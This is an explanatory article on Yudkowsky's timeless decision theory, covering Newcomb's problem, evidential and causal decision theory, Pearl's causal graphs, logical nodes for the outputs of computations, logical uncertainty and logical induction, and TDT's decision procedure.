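# Timeless decision theory and its causal graphs with logical nodes

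## Newcomb's problem, two standard decision theories and causal graphs

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence, sketched in forum posts in 2009 and developed at length in a 2010 paper. Decision theory studies how someone should choose, given their beliefs and goals. Rival decision theories agree about most ordinary decisions but disagree when some other process has predicted or copied the chooser's decision, and TDT is a proposal for those cases. It starts from causal graphs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about cause and effect, and adds a new kind of node that represents the still unknown output of a computation. The agent then chooses as if it were setting the output of its own decision computation, wherever that computation runs.

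### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem came from William Newcomb, a Californian physicist. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, and they have argued about it ever since.

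Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, tells it with a superintelligence from another galaxy, the Predictor, which sets two boxes before a human being. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The human may take box B alone or take both. If the Predictor expects the human to take only box B, it puts the million in; if it expects the human to take both, it leaves box B empty. By the time the human chooses, the Predictor has gone and nothing can alter the contents. It has played a thousand such games, against people of both kinds, and has predicted correctly every time. (Nozick's original being is a little weaker: the chooser is almost certain that its prediction will be correct.)

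| | Box B holds $1,000,000 | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking only box B is based on past players' results. Everyone who took both boxes got $1,000, and everyone who took only box B got $1,000,000, so anyone who wants the larger amount should take only box B.

The argument for taking both boxes is based on the table. In each column the lower entry is $1,000 more than the upper one, and the choice cannot change which column applies. Decision theorists call the underlying principle dominance. An act is the better choice if it is better whether or not some condition holds, and it has no causal influence on that condition. Yudkowsky adds a friend who can see into the back of box B but cannot signal to the chooser. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, the chooser would get $1,000 more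 by also taking box A. Nozick favoured taking both boxes, though he suspected that an adequate solution would have to go deeper than his paper did.

Two-boxers have to explain why they end up poorer than one-boxers. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who wrote an early defence of two-boxing in 1978, held that a good predictor who rewards irrationality will naturally make irrational people rich. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* states this defence more sharply by noting that a two-boxer who finds box B empty would have got $0 instead of $1,000 by leaving box A behind. Yudkowsky objects that the Predictor responds only to which boxes a person will take, so someone who takes box B alone for a silly reason gets the same million as someone who does it for a good one. This answers the charge that the game is prejudiced against a way of thinking, but it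 doesn't refute the dominance argument, since a two-boxer can accept all of it and still point to the extra $1,000 in box A.

Timing creates a further difficulty for the two-boxer. Before the Predictor makes its prediction, she would irrevocably bind herself to taking only box B if she could, because this would cause the Predictor to put the money in. In Yudkowsky's variant, the Predictor waits in 10% of games, watches the choice and fills box B accordingly; in the other 90% it predicts as before. A two-boxer who does not know which kind of game she is in will take only box B, since a 10% chance of bringing about a million dollars is worth far more than $1,000. She therefore gets the million every time. If, before the Predictor moved, a friend truthfully told her which kind of game it was, then nine times in ten she would learn that the Predictor moves first, take both boxes and get $1,000.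 Her average would fall from $1,000,000 to $100,900, so she should pay the friend not to tell her.

Yudkowsky regards a willingness to pay for ignorance as a terrible sign in a theory of choice. Causal decision theorists can answer that the friend's news also changes what the Predictor will do, and that even in ordinary games a player can lose by being known to have information. But this answer is awkward when the news is true and concerns the chooser's own situation.

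### Expected utility and two ways of weighting it

Both camps turned their arguments into formulas that are versions of expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose an agent gives chocolate ice cream a utility of 10, vanilla 5 and nothing 0. A 10% chance of chocolate has an expected utility of 1 and a 30% chance of vanilla has 1.5, so the agent would swap the first for the second. It would also give up a 90% chance of vanilla (4.5) for a 50% chance of chocolate (5). Doubling every utility, or adding 7 to each, would not change the agent's choices, because they depend only on how the expected utilities compare.

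Nozick presented Newcomb's problem as a clash between dominance and expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the later disagreement is about the probabilities used to weight outcomes when calculating expected utility. These probabilities depend on the act, and the question is what sort of dependence should count.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability. Writing *a* for the act, *x* for an outcome and *u(x)* for its utility, the rule is to choose the act with the highest value of

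EU(a) = Σₓ u(x) · P(x | a)

where P(x | a) is the probability of *x* given the news that one performs *a*. Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the news with an intervention:

EU(a) = Σₓ u(x) · P(x | do(a))

where P(x | do(a)) is the probability of *x* when something sets the act to *a* from outside, leaving its causes alone. In Yudkowsky's paraphrase, an evidential agent performs the act it would be glad to hear it had performed, and a causal agent performs the act it expects to have the best physical effect.

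Suppose the Predictor correctly predicts 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and that utility equals dollars. Under EDT, taking only box B is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both boxes is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. An EDT agent therefore takes only box B, and would do so whenever the Predictor's accuracy exceeded 50.05%. Under CDT, the act has no influence on box B, so the probability that it is full is the same number *p* whichever act the agent chooses. Taking only box B is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes, because doing so is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, regardless of the Predictor's accuracy.

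The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the states that head a payoff table's columns to be independent of the acts that label its rows. In Newcomb's problem the contents of box B are causally but not probabilistically independent of the act, so the camps disagree about whether the table above is proper. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that what people find obvious in familiar decisions does not settle which kind of dependence matters.

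### Seeing and doing on a causal graph

To use the CDT formula, we need a way to compute probabilities under do(a), which Pearl's causal graphs provide. A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Each variable also has a rule that determines its probabilities from the values of the variables with arrows into it.

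Yudkowsky, following Pearl's book *Causality* (2000), teaches the method with a slippery sidewalk. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and sprinkler each influence how wet the sidewalk is, and the wetness influences how slippery it is. Call the five variables X₁ (season), X₂ (rain), X₃ (sprinkler), X₄ (wetness) and X₅ (slipperiness), with small letters for particular values. Probability theory by itself allows anyone to write the joint probability of five facts as a product in which each fact is conditional on all the earlier ones:

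P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) · P(x₅ | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄)

This holds for any five facts whatever and so predicts nothing. The graph yields a shorter product, in which each variable is conditional only on its direct causes:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁) · P(x₄ | x₂, x₃) · P(x₅ | x₄)

The shorter product would be wrong if, for instance, the sprinkler had a rain sensor. The probability that it is on would then depend on the rain as well as the season, and measurements would show that the graph lacks an arrow from rain to sprinkler. Yudkowsky gives a numerical example for one combination of values.

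| Factor | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P(x₁) | it is summer | 0.25 |
| P(x₂ given x₁) | no rain, in summer | 0.80 |
| P(x₃ given x₁) | sprinkler on, in summer | 0.30 |
| P(x₄ given x₂, x₃) | sidewalk damp, with no rain and the sprinkler on | 0.99 |
| P(x₅ given x₄) | sidewalk treacherous, when damp | 0.80 |

Multiplied out, 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.99 × 0.8 comes to about 0.048.

The arrows, which so far have only shortened the arithmetic, start to matter when someone intervenes. Rain and wet sidewalks are correlated, and the correlation alone fits at least three explanations. Rain may make sidewalks wet, wet sidewalks may cause rain, or a hidden common cause may produce both, which in Yudkowsky's example is pink rabbits from inside the hollow Earth. Pouring water on the sidewalk and seeing no rain refutes the second explanation, and seeding the clouds and finding the sidewalk wet refutes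 the third.

Pearl's rule for such an experiment is to delete the arrows into the variable that the experimenter sets and to leave the rest of the graph unchanged. This is an intervention. In the formula, the factor for that variable disappears:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₅ | do(x₄)) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁) · P(x₅ | x₄)

The factor P(x₄ | x₂, x₃) drops out because the wetness no longer depends on the weather or the sprinkler. The probability of the combination in the table barely changes, from 0.0475 to 0.048, since the sprinkler would have left the sidewalk damp 99% of the time anyway. The contrast is clearer in the probability of rain, which is 20% on a summer day. Yudkowsky gives no figures for the other combinations, so this example assumes that rain always leaves the sidewalk damp and that without rain or sprinkler it stays dry. The sidewalk is then damp on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.99 = 43.8%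 of summer days, so a passer-by who sees a damp sidewalk should raise the probability of rain to 0.2 / 0.438, or about 46%. Someone who has just emptied a bucket over the sidewalk should leave it at 20%.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent treats its own act as an intervention, while under evidential decision theory (EDT) it treats the act as an observation. In CDT's causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's earlier state of mind influences both the prediction and the choice. Intervening on the choice cuts the arrow from that state of mind to the choice and doesn't change what is in box B.

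### Screening off and the Markov condition

Causal graphs rest on an assumption about everything they leave out, and TDT grew from a case where the assumption fails. To state it, Yudkowsky rewrites the graph as a list of computations. The wetness of the sidewalk, for example, becomes

X₄ ← f₄(X₂, X₃, u₄)

where f₄ is a fixed function and u₄ collects every influence on the wetness that the graph does not model: a leaking pipe, perhaps, or a passing dog. Each variable has such a line and its own *u*. The arrow means assignment, as in a programming language, so an intervention simply replaces the whole line with X₄ ← damp. All the uncertainty now sits in the *u* terms. The Markov condition is the requirement that these unmodelled influences be independent of one another.

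When the condition holds, the graph shows which pieces of knowledge make others irrelevant. Season and slipperiness are correlated, but they become independent once we know exactly how wet the sidewalk is, because knowing the season then doesn't help us predict how slippery it is. Wetness is said to screen off slipperiness from season. Learning the value of a common effect instead makes its independent causes correlated. Rain and sprinkler are independent within a single season, but someone who finds the sidewalk wet and the sky clear will suspect the sprinkler.

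Yudkowsky uses dice to show how the Markov condition can fail. Someone rolls a six-sided die, writes down the number and sends one sealed copy to Outer Mongolia and another to Neptune. At each place, a confederate rolls another die and adds the number in the envelope to the result. The confederates time their rolls so that light could not travel between the two places before both rolls are over.

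Since neither roll can affect the other, a natural first graph has two separate pieces, with an arrow from the Mongolian die to the Mongolian sum and an arrow from the Neptunian die to the Neptunian sum. This graph gives the right probabilities for each sum alone but the wrong ones for the two together. If the Mongolian die shows 5, for example, the sums from 6 to 11 are equally likely, as they should be. But with no path between the pieces, the graph makes the two sums independent, so it gives a 10 in Mongolia together with a 4 on Neptune a probability of 1/12 × 1/12, or 1 in 144. The true probability is zero, because a sum of 10 needs at least a 4 in the envelope, and then the sum on Neptune is at least 5.

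The trouble lies in the unmodelled terms. The first graph leaves the envelope's number inside the *u* of each sum, and because both envelopes contain the same number, those two terms are equal. Pearl's notation allows a dashed arc between the sums as a warning that their unmodelled influences are linked, but a graph with such an arc no longer gives a joint probability by simple multiplication. The better repair is to make the shared number a node of its own, with one arrow to each sum:

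- envelope ← f₁(u₁)
- Mongolian sum ← f₂(envelope, u₂)
- Neptunian sum ← f₃(envelope, u₃)

Now u₂ and u₃ contain only the local dice, which are independent, so the Markov condition holds again. The new node also screens off one sum from the other. Before anyone opens an envelope, learning that the sum in Mongolia is 10 narrows the shared number to 4, 5 or 6, which changes the probabilities for the sum on Neptune. Once an observer finds a 4 in an envelope, each sum from 5 to 10 on Neptune has a probability of 1/6, whatever the sum in Mongolia.

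Nothing travels between the planets. Yudkowsky compares the situation to sending one sock of a matched pair to Proxima Centauri: a person who looks at the sock left behind immediately learns the colour of the distant one, but only that person's beliefs have changed. The Markov condition does rule out a correlation with no explanation. If two coins in distant places landed in the same order for a thousand flips, nobody would accept that they matched by chance. One must influence the other, or something must influence both. TDT addresses the case where an observer has inspected every physical cause that two processes share and still expects their results to match. To account for this correlation, Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of a computation.

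### The posts of 2009 and the paper of 2010

By August 2009, timeless decision theory (TDT) had a name on LessWrong, a forum about rationality, but no full explanation. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, saw "little hope" that Yudkowsky would publish it soon and offered his own synthesis, from which updateless decision theory later grew. Dai also asked why Yudkowsky had not mentioned earlier that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Yudkowsky replied later that month with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), which states the theory in one sentence: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". He described the post as a list of starting ideas and thought a proper explanation would take a small book. In *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I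 Can't Solve*, he listed cases the theory could not handle. He explained the theory further in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a reply to Gary Drescher, who had proposed an alternative.

The Singularity Institute in San Francisco, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the long paper in 2010. In its abstract, Yudkowsky claims that TDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem, agrees with CDT in a family of problems where EDT seems to go wrong, and allows two players to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He also claims that, on a large class of problems, an evidential or causal agent would imitate a timeless one if it could. The paper proposes both a way of drawing the graph and a rule for choosing with it. Yudkowsky says that using the graphs does not commit anyone to the rule.

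The rule is the less finished of the two. In September 2010, a reader looked through the first copy for the promised "formal presentation of a timeless decision algorithm". He found a justification by example, and then a note that the manuscript had been cut off (forum comment, *Does anyone else agree that, as a piece of expository writing*). A cleaned-up copy of the manuscript came out later.

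## A graph node for the output of a computation

In the envelope example, once an observer opened an envelope and found the shared number, the two sums became independent. Yudkowsky changes the example so that the observer can inspect everything at both places and still expect the results to match.

### Two calculators and one product

One calculator is in Mongolia and another is on Neptune. At 5 p.m. on Tuesday each will multiply 678 by 987 and display the result, and no light signal can pass between them in time to affect either result. Beforehand, an observer travels to both places and inspects the machines transistor by transistor. She confirms that each holds the numbers 678 and 987 and will multiply them, but she doesn't do the multiplication herself. A reliable informant tells her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. She has no reason to favour either number, so she gives each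 a probability of 50%.

The observer is also sure that the displays will match, but an ordinary causal graph cannot represent this. Such a graph contains the two calculators and any physical causes they share. She already knows the full state of both calculators, which screens off one display from the other. The displays are therefore independent in the graph, and their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities.

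| Mongolia shows | Neptune shows | Probability on the ordinary graph | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669186 | 669186 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 669186 | 669168 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 669168 | 669186 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 669168 | 669168 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Yudkowsky uses bets to show that the difference matters. The observer would pay $1 for either of two tickets, one that pays $10 if Mongolia shows 669186 and one that pays $10 if Neptune shows 669168. Each is worth $5 to her, and the ordinary graph gives the same value. But she should not pay even 10 cents for a ticket that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 *and* Neptune shows 669168, because the displays will match and the ticket will never pay. The ordinary graph values it at 0.25 × $100 = $25, so someone who trusted that graph would pay $24 for it and be certain to lose the money.

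A ticket that pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 *or* Neptune shows 669168 will pay whichever answer is right, so buying it for $2 guarantees a profit of 10 cents. Under the ordinary graph, its expected value is only 0.75 × $2.10, or about $1.58. Someone who relied on that graph would refuse to buy the ticket for $2, and would sell one for $1.60 and then owe $2.10.

Inspecting the machines more carefully would not help the observer, because she already knows the complete state of each one, and that state determines what it will display. She is uncertain about a consequence of things she knows, which is called logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) contrasts this with empirical uncertainty, using the example of a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, or because the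 program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and we haven't done the calculation. We have to look at the coin to find out how it landed, but we can find out about the digit just by thinking for longer.

As with the coin, an observer who has completely examined a die and its surroundings may still be unable to predict how it will land, but information from elsewhere would not improve her guess. If she learned the result of the calculator on Neptune, however, she would know exactly what result to expect from the one in Mongolia.

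The ordinary graph works for a logically omniscient reasoner, someone who knows everything that follows from her beliefs. She would assign probability 1 to each display showing 669186, the true product, and multiplying 1 by 1 gives the correct joint probability. The graph fails for reasoners like us who, in Yudkowsky's words, do not always have enough computing power "to know what we believe".

### The repaired graph

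The repair is the one that worked for the envelopes, which was to give the shared unknown a node of its own. Yudkowsky's graph has six nodes:

- factory ← f₁(u₁)
- Mongolian calculator ← f₂(factory)
- Neptunian calculator ← f₃(factory)
- product ← f₄(u₄)
- Mongolian display ← f₅(product, Mongolian calculator)
- Neptunian display ← f₆(product, Neptunian calculator)

The same factory built both machines, so they start in similar states. Each calculator node stands for the state of a machine before it runs. The product is a logical node, meaning it stands for the unknown output of a fixed computation and has arrows to the physical processes that run that computation. Each display depends on both the product and its own calculator, since a working machine will show the product and a broken one may show something else.

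The term u₁ covers whatever is uncertain about the factory. The term u₄ covers the observer's ignorance of the product, with 50% on each value. These two terms are independent, so the Markov condition holds and multiplication gives correct joint probabilities again. Once the observer has found both calculators in working order, the probability that both displays show 669186 is

0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 0 = 0.5

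where the first term covers the case in which the product is 669186 and the second the case in which it is 669168. The probability that Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168 is 0.5 × 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 × 1 = 0.

The factory is a common cause of both displays, but it explains only some of their correlation, and only before the inspection. If the observer feared a bad batch of chips, for example, a garbled display in Mongolia would make her worry about the calculator on Neptune. Once she has inspected both calculators, nothing more about the factory bears on either display. Inspecting the factory completely would have the same effect. The displays remain correlated after she knows all this, so the correlation must come from something that the inspection leaves unknown. Two calculators from unrelated manufacturers would match just as reliably.

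Yudkowsky calls the product a latent node because nobody observes it directly. We learn its value from a physical process that it points to in the graph, such as a pocket calculator, a page of long multiplication or neurons doing mental arithmetic. If the observer's own pocket calculator shows 669186, she can predict both distant displays. Each remaining doubt, such as a worry that stray radiation will strike one of the circuits, concerns only one machine. The product therefore screens off each display from the other.

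The observer learns nothing about one display from an intervention on the other. If a vandal rewires the Mongolian display so that it shows 669186 whatever the calculator does, she should still assign a 50% probability to the Neptune display showing 669186. No arrow runs from a physical node to the product, because nothing that happens in Mongolia can change the value of 678 × 987.

### When one calculator disagrees

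Yudkowsky used a similar example in 2009, with the product 123 × 456. In one variant, three calculators have slightly random transistors, and two show 56088 while the third shows 56086. Most people would conclude that the product is 56088 and that the third calculator made an error. A graph with a logical node for the product supports the same reasoning, because each reading is evidence for a possible value in proportion to how probable the reading would be if that value were correct.

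He gave no error rate, so suppose that each calculator shows the right answer 99% of the time, that 56088 and 56086 are the only candidates, and that they start out equally probable. The three readings then have these probabilities:

- if the product is 56088: 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.009801
- if the product is 56086: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000099

The ratio is 99 to 1, so the observer should be 99% sure that the product is 56088. The differing reading cancels one of the other two, which leaves her with the evidence of a single calculator. She should therefore expect a fourth calculator to show 56088 with a probability of 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 98%. On an ordinary graph of fully inspected machines, the first three readings would not change what she expects from the fourth.

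### Computations and algorithms

A logical node must stand for a computation, which is an algorithm with all its inputs fixed. "Multiply" and "multiply by 987" are only algorithms, because their outputs still vary with the input. "Multiply 678 by 987" is a computation, and it has exactly one output. Yudkowsky assumes that the same computation has the same output everywhere.

If a node represented an algorithm rather than a computation on a specific input, the graph would lead to contradictions. Suppose one node stood for the output of "multiply by 987", with arrows to two working calculators, a Mongolian one with the input 678 and a Neptunian one with the input 679. The Mongolian calculator would display 669186 and the Neptunian one 670173. But a node has only one value, and both calculators display it, so the graph would imply that these numbers are equal. Separate nodes for 678 × 987 and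 679 × 987 remove the contradiction.

Likewise, a person who follows one rule in two different situations is running two computations, and may correctly reach different answers.

### Impossible possible worlds

The repaired graph combines two kinds of ignorance. If the observer doesn't know whether the factory's chips are sound, she is unsure which of several possible worlds she lives in. She is also unsure of the product 678 × 987, and she gives the answer 669168 a probability of one half even though it is wrong in every possible world. Yudkowsky describes this as uncertainty about "impossible possible worlds", a phrase he credits to Cresswell (1970). Arithmetic rules out a world where that answer is right, but the observer still treats it as possible because she hasn't done the calculation.

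The last digits of the two factors are 8 and 7, and 8 × 7 = 56, so the product must end in 6. Anyone who knows the multiplication tables already has enough information to choose between the two answers with very little work, but until she does that work, 50% is a reasonable probability.

Standard probability theory does not allow this state of mind, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In the logician's sense of "implies", every statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies every truth of arithmetic. A reasoner who obeyed the rule would therefore have to be as sure of each arithmetical truth as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. In the calculator example, she would have to give 669186 a probability of 1 from the start. Garrabrant and colleagues write that this problem was recognized at least as early as 1950, by I. J. Good.

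The 50% on the product node thus breaks a rule of the theory that the rest of the graph relies on. This causes no trouble in a small graph, because the probabilities of the node's two values add up to 1 and the multiplication still works. It becomes a serious problem when a reasoner has many mathematical beliefs that ought to be consistent with each other, as the observer's belief about the product ought to be consistent with her belief about 8 × 7.

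### The probability of a fixed number

Some statisticians would object to the 50% for another reason. They would argue that the product of 678 and 987 is a fixed number, so it either is 669186 or is not, and giving that a probability makes no sense. Yudkowsky answers that this argument would rule out probabilities for much more than arithmetic. A die roll that someone has written down and sealed in an envelope is fixed too, but a person who hasn't seen it can sensibly give a 4 a probability of 1/6. A ball drawn from a churning barrel of 30 red and 10 white balls has a 75% probability of being red, even though the collisions inside the barrel may fully determine which ball comes out. He takes this point from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that probability measures someone's ignorance. Yudkowsky also flipped a coin to decide which of the two products to print first, and asks whether the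 objector would at least allow a 50% probability that the first one printed is correct.

His stronger reply, which he limits to decision theory, is that people sometimes have to choose. Suppose a gunman makes someone pick one of two gambles. In the first, they are shot if the product is 669186. In the second, they are shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, a 15 in 16 chance of death. Someone who hasn't worked out the product should pick the first gamble. If the second gamble instead killed them only when two coin tosses both landed tails, a 1 in 4 chance, they should prefer the coins. These choices put their probability for 669186 between 25% and 94%, and further gambles would narrow it to about 50%. The first gamble was the better choice given what they knew, even though the product is 669186 and picking it would have killed them.

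This shows that a chooser needs some number to weigh against other risks, but not that such numbers must obey the laws of probability. For the second claim, Yudkowsky relies on the Dutch book argument, according to which anyone whose degrees of belief break those laws will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. But as Garrabrant and colleagues report, Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker can run a Dutch book against anyone who doesn't know a logical fact that the bookmaker knows. A bookmaker who had done the multiplication could sell the observer a $1 ticket on 669168 for 49 cents and be certain of keeping the money. Taken strictly, the argument implies that every reasoner with logical uncertainty is irrational, including one who sensibly assigns 50%. It must be weakened before it can support probabilities on logical nodes.

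### The arrow from a number to a machine

In Yudkowsky's view, our uncertainty about the product behaves like a cause. It makes the displays dependent on each other, and removing it makes them independent. He warns against reading an arrow from the product to a display as a claim that a number physically lights up the screen, and he doesn't claim that numbers exist in a realm of their own. He adds that physics has no fundamental object called a calculator either, yet we can still make good predictions with a graph that has a node for one.

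This is a good answer as long as we use the graph only to predict. But a causal graph also describes what would happen under interventions, so an arrow from the logical node for the product to the displays implies that the displays would have been different if the product had been. We can test the arrow from sprinkler to sidewalk by turning on the sprinkler, but we can't test the arrow from the product by giving 678 × 987 another value. Giving the right correlations is therefore not enough to justify a decision theory that intervenes on logical nodes.

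### Where the probabilities come from

The observer got her 50% probability from an informant who had narrowed the answer to two numbers. The 2010 paper offers no general method for assigning probabilities to the output of a computation that nobody has worked out. Yudkowsky treats this as a separate problem from how to make decisions, and suggests asking a human mathematician for the time being.

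Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published six years later, is a general method of this kind. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. Each day a slow process of deduction may reveal more theorems, and traders buy and sell shares at that day's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can exploit them with an efficient strategy, meaning one whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days.

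Suppose the price of a sentence kept swinging forever between less than 40 cents and more than 60 cents. A trader could repeatedly buy a share when the price was low and sell it when the price was high, making at least 20 cents each time without knowing what the sentence meant. Since no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, its prices must eventually settle. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this holds for every sentence and that the final prices satisfy the laws of probability. They also prove that if the late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as *n* grows. The criterion is a weakened ban on Dutch books because it protects the reasoner only against bookmakers with limited computing power. It avoids Eells's objection because temporary ignorance of one product does not allow anyone to make unlimited gains.

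Logical induction, however, is of limited help with the two calculators. Its guarantees concern the long run and do not determine the probability it assigns to a particular answer for one product on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and there is no obvious way to direct it to a question that matters for a decision.

Some of these limits are unavoidable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no program can compute a function that gives a probability of 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and adds up the probabilities of sentences that the axioms prove incompatible. At best, a program can produce a series of estimates that approach the right probability, without ever indicating how close they are or whether they are too high or too low.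 The final prices of a logical inductor fit this description, since the market approaches them day by day and no program can calculate in general how long this will take.

Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for a middle way by defining probabilities over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that need not be consistent. A reasoner would not have to know every theorem, but if she had learned A and that A implies B, she would have to be certain of B. This would put a formal condition on the kind of world that Yudkowsky's observer imagines, though so far it is only a proposal. Other recent work accepts that such probabilities exist. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) allows a predictor to give probabilities between 0 and 1 to statements that enough computation would settle, and attributes them to "computational uncertainty". *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey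 for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

Even with a perfect method, an agent comparing its options would still have to work out what would follow if its own computation had each of several outputs, although it can have only one. Mathematicians ask similar questions, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, and often give sensible answers. Garrabrant and colleagues list how a reasoner should answer such questions among their open problems.

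## Choosing by intervening on the agent's own computation

The observer with the two calculators only makes predictions. Yudkowsky makes a second addition to causal graphs so that an agent can use them to choose. The agent should represent its own decision as the output of a computation, using a logical node with an arrow to every physical process that runs that computation. A causal graph with such a node is a timeless decision diagram. The agent uses it to compare what would follow from each possible output of its computation.

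### Decisions have causes

An intervention deletes the arrows into a variable. Yudkowsky warns against taking this to mean that the experimenter's decision came from nowhere. When someone empties a bucket over the sidewalk, the wetness variable loses its arrows, but the person still caused the wetness. In 1988 Pearl suggested an equivalent graph that includes this person's decision as an extra node with an arrow to the wetness. The node's value is either "idle" or a command such as "make it damp". Rain and sprinkler determine the wetness as before while the node is idle, and a command overrides them.

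A causal graph can leave out a variable's causes without harm if they affect the rest of the graph only through that variable, as the Markov condition requires. No arrow leads into the season, for example, though the Earth's orbit causes the seasons. The extra node can likewise have causes that the graph leaves out.

Human decisions often break this condition. A researcher who wants to know whether wetting a sidewalk brings rain may postpone the experiment until the rain stops, and her decisions will then make wetting and rain correlated. Medical researchers therefore flip coins to decide which patients get a drug. Yudkowsky argues that this works because the causes of the coin's landing have nothing to do with the patients' health, even if a physicist could have predicted the flip. A list of random flips would be useless if an earlier trial had used it to assign another drug to the same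 patients. Anyone who takes these precautions is treating human decisions as effects.

People do the same in everyday life when they expect that a passer-by is more likely to pick up a $50 bill than a $1 bill. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent's model of the world should show the causes of its own decision, just as it would show the causes of anyone else's.

This argument supports giving the decision a node with arrows into it, but it doesn't show that the node must be a logical one. Like the calculators' product, a decision needs a logical node if the computation that produces it runs more than once. To show how this could happen with a human decision, Yudkowsky borrows the roboticist Hans Moravec's idea of machines that copy a brain neuron by neuron onto a computer. Someone could then run the copy twice on the same inputs. Readers who reject the idea can instead imagine a species whose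 minds run on copyable hardware. If a decision computation runs only once and nobody predicts it, its logical node has a single arrow, to the agent's act, and the new graph leads to the same choice as causal decision theory (CDT).

### The decision procedure

Timeless decision theory (TDT) uses the diagram in five steps:

1. Draw a timeless decision diagram of the situation.
2. Condition on the known starting state of the agent's computation, which includes its beliefs, its preferences and its method of choosing.
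3. Set the computation's logical node to one of the available outputs, delete any arrows into that node, and recompute everything that depends on it.
4. Work out the expected utility of the result, and do the same for every other output.
5. Return the output with the highest expected utility.

If D is the logical node for the agent's decision, the quantity to maximise is

EU(a) = Σₓ u(x) · P(x | do(D = a))

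CDT uses the same formula with the physical act in place of D, so only the effects of that act can differ between options. Under TDT, anything that depends on D can differ, including another run of the computation that is far away or has already finished.

The second step helps the agent in the same way that inspecting the machines helped the observer. Genes and upbringing influence a decision, and may also influence the outcome in other ways. But they influence the decision through the starting state of the computation, so an agent that knows this state can learn nothing more about them from its own output. The arrows that the third step deletes therefore no longer carry any information, so deleting them does no harm. Yudkowsky thinks this explains why it is right to represent a choice as an intervention, which CDT simply assumes.

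The explanation assumes that the agent knows a good deal about itself. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky concedes that the theory, as he had formulated it, does not cover an agent that cannot observe its own preferences. Most people are unable to do this at least some of the time.

### The formula and its reference to itself

Yudkowsky's 2009 formula for the rule was:

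argmax[A in Actions] Σ[O in Outcomes] Utility(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

Its parts have the following meanings:

- **argmax[A in Actions]** picks out the action A for which the sum after it is largest.
- **Σ[O in Outcomes]** adds up one term for each possible outcome O.
- **Utility(O)** is the value the agent places on that outcome.
- **this computation** is the computation that is evaluating the formula.
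- **□→** is the counterfactual arrow, which Yudkowsky typed as "[]->". "X = x □→ Y" means that Y would result if an intervention set X to x.
- **| rest of universe** means "given everything else the agent knows", including the starting state of its computation.

The arrow confused some readers. One asked whether the last factor was just the probability of O given that A is the output. That would be an ordinary conditional probability, as in evidential decision theory (EDT), and would let the agent reason from its output back to its causes. The counterfactual arrow lets the agent reason only from its output to the consequences.

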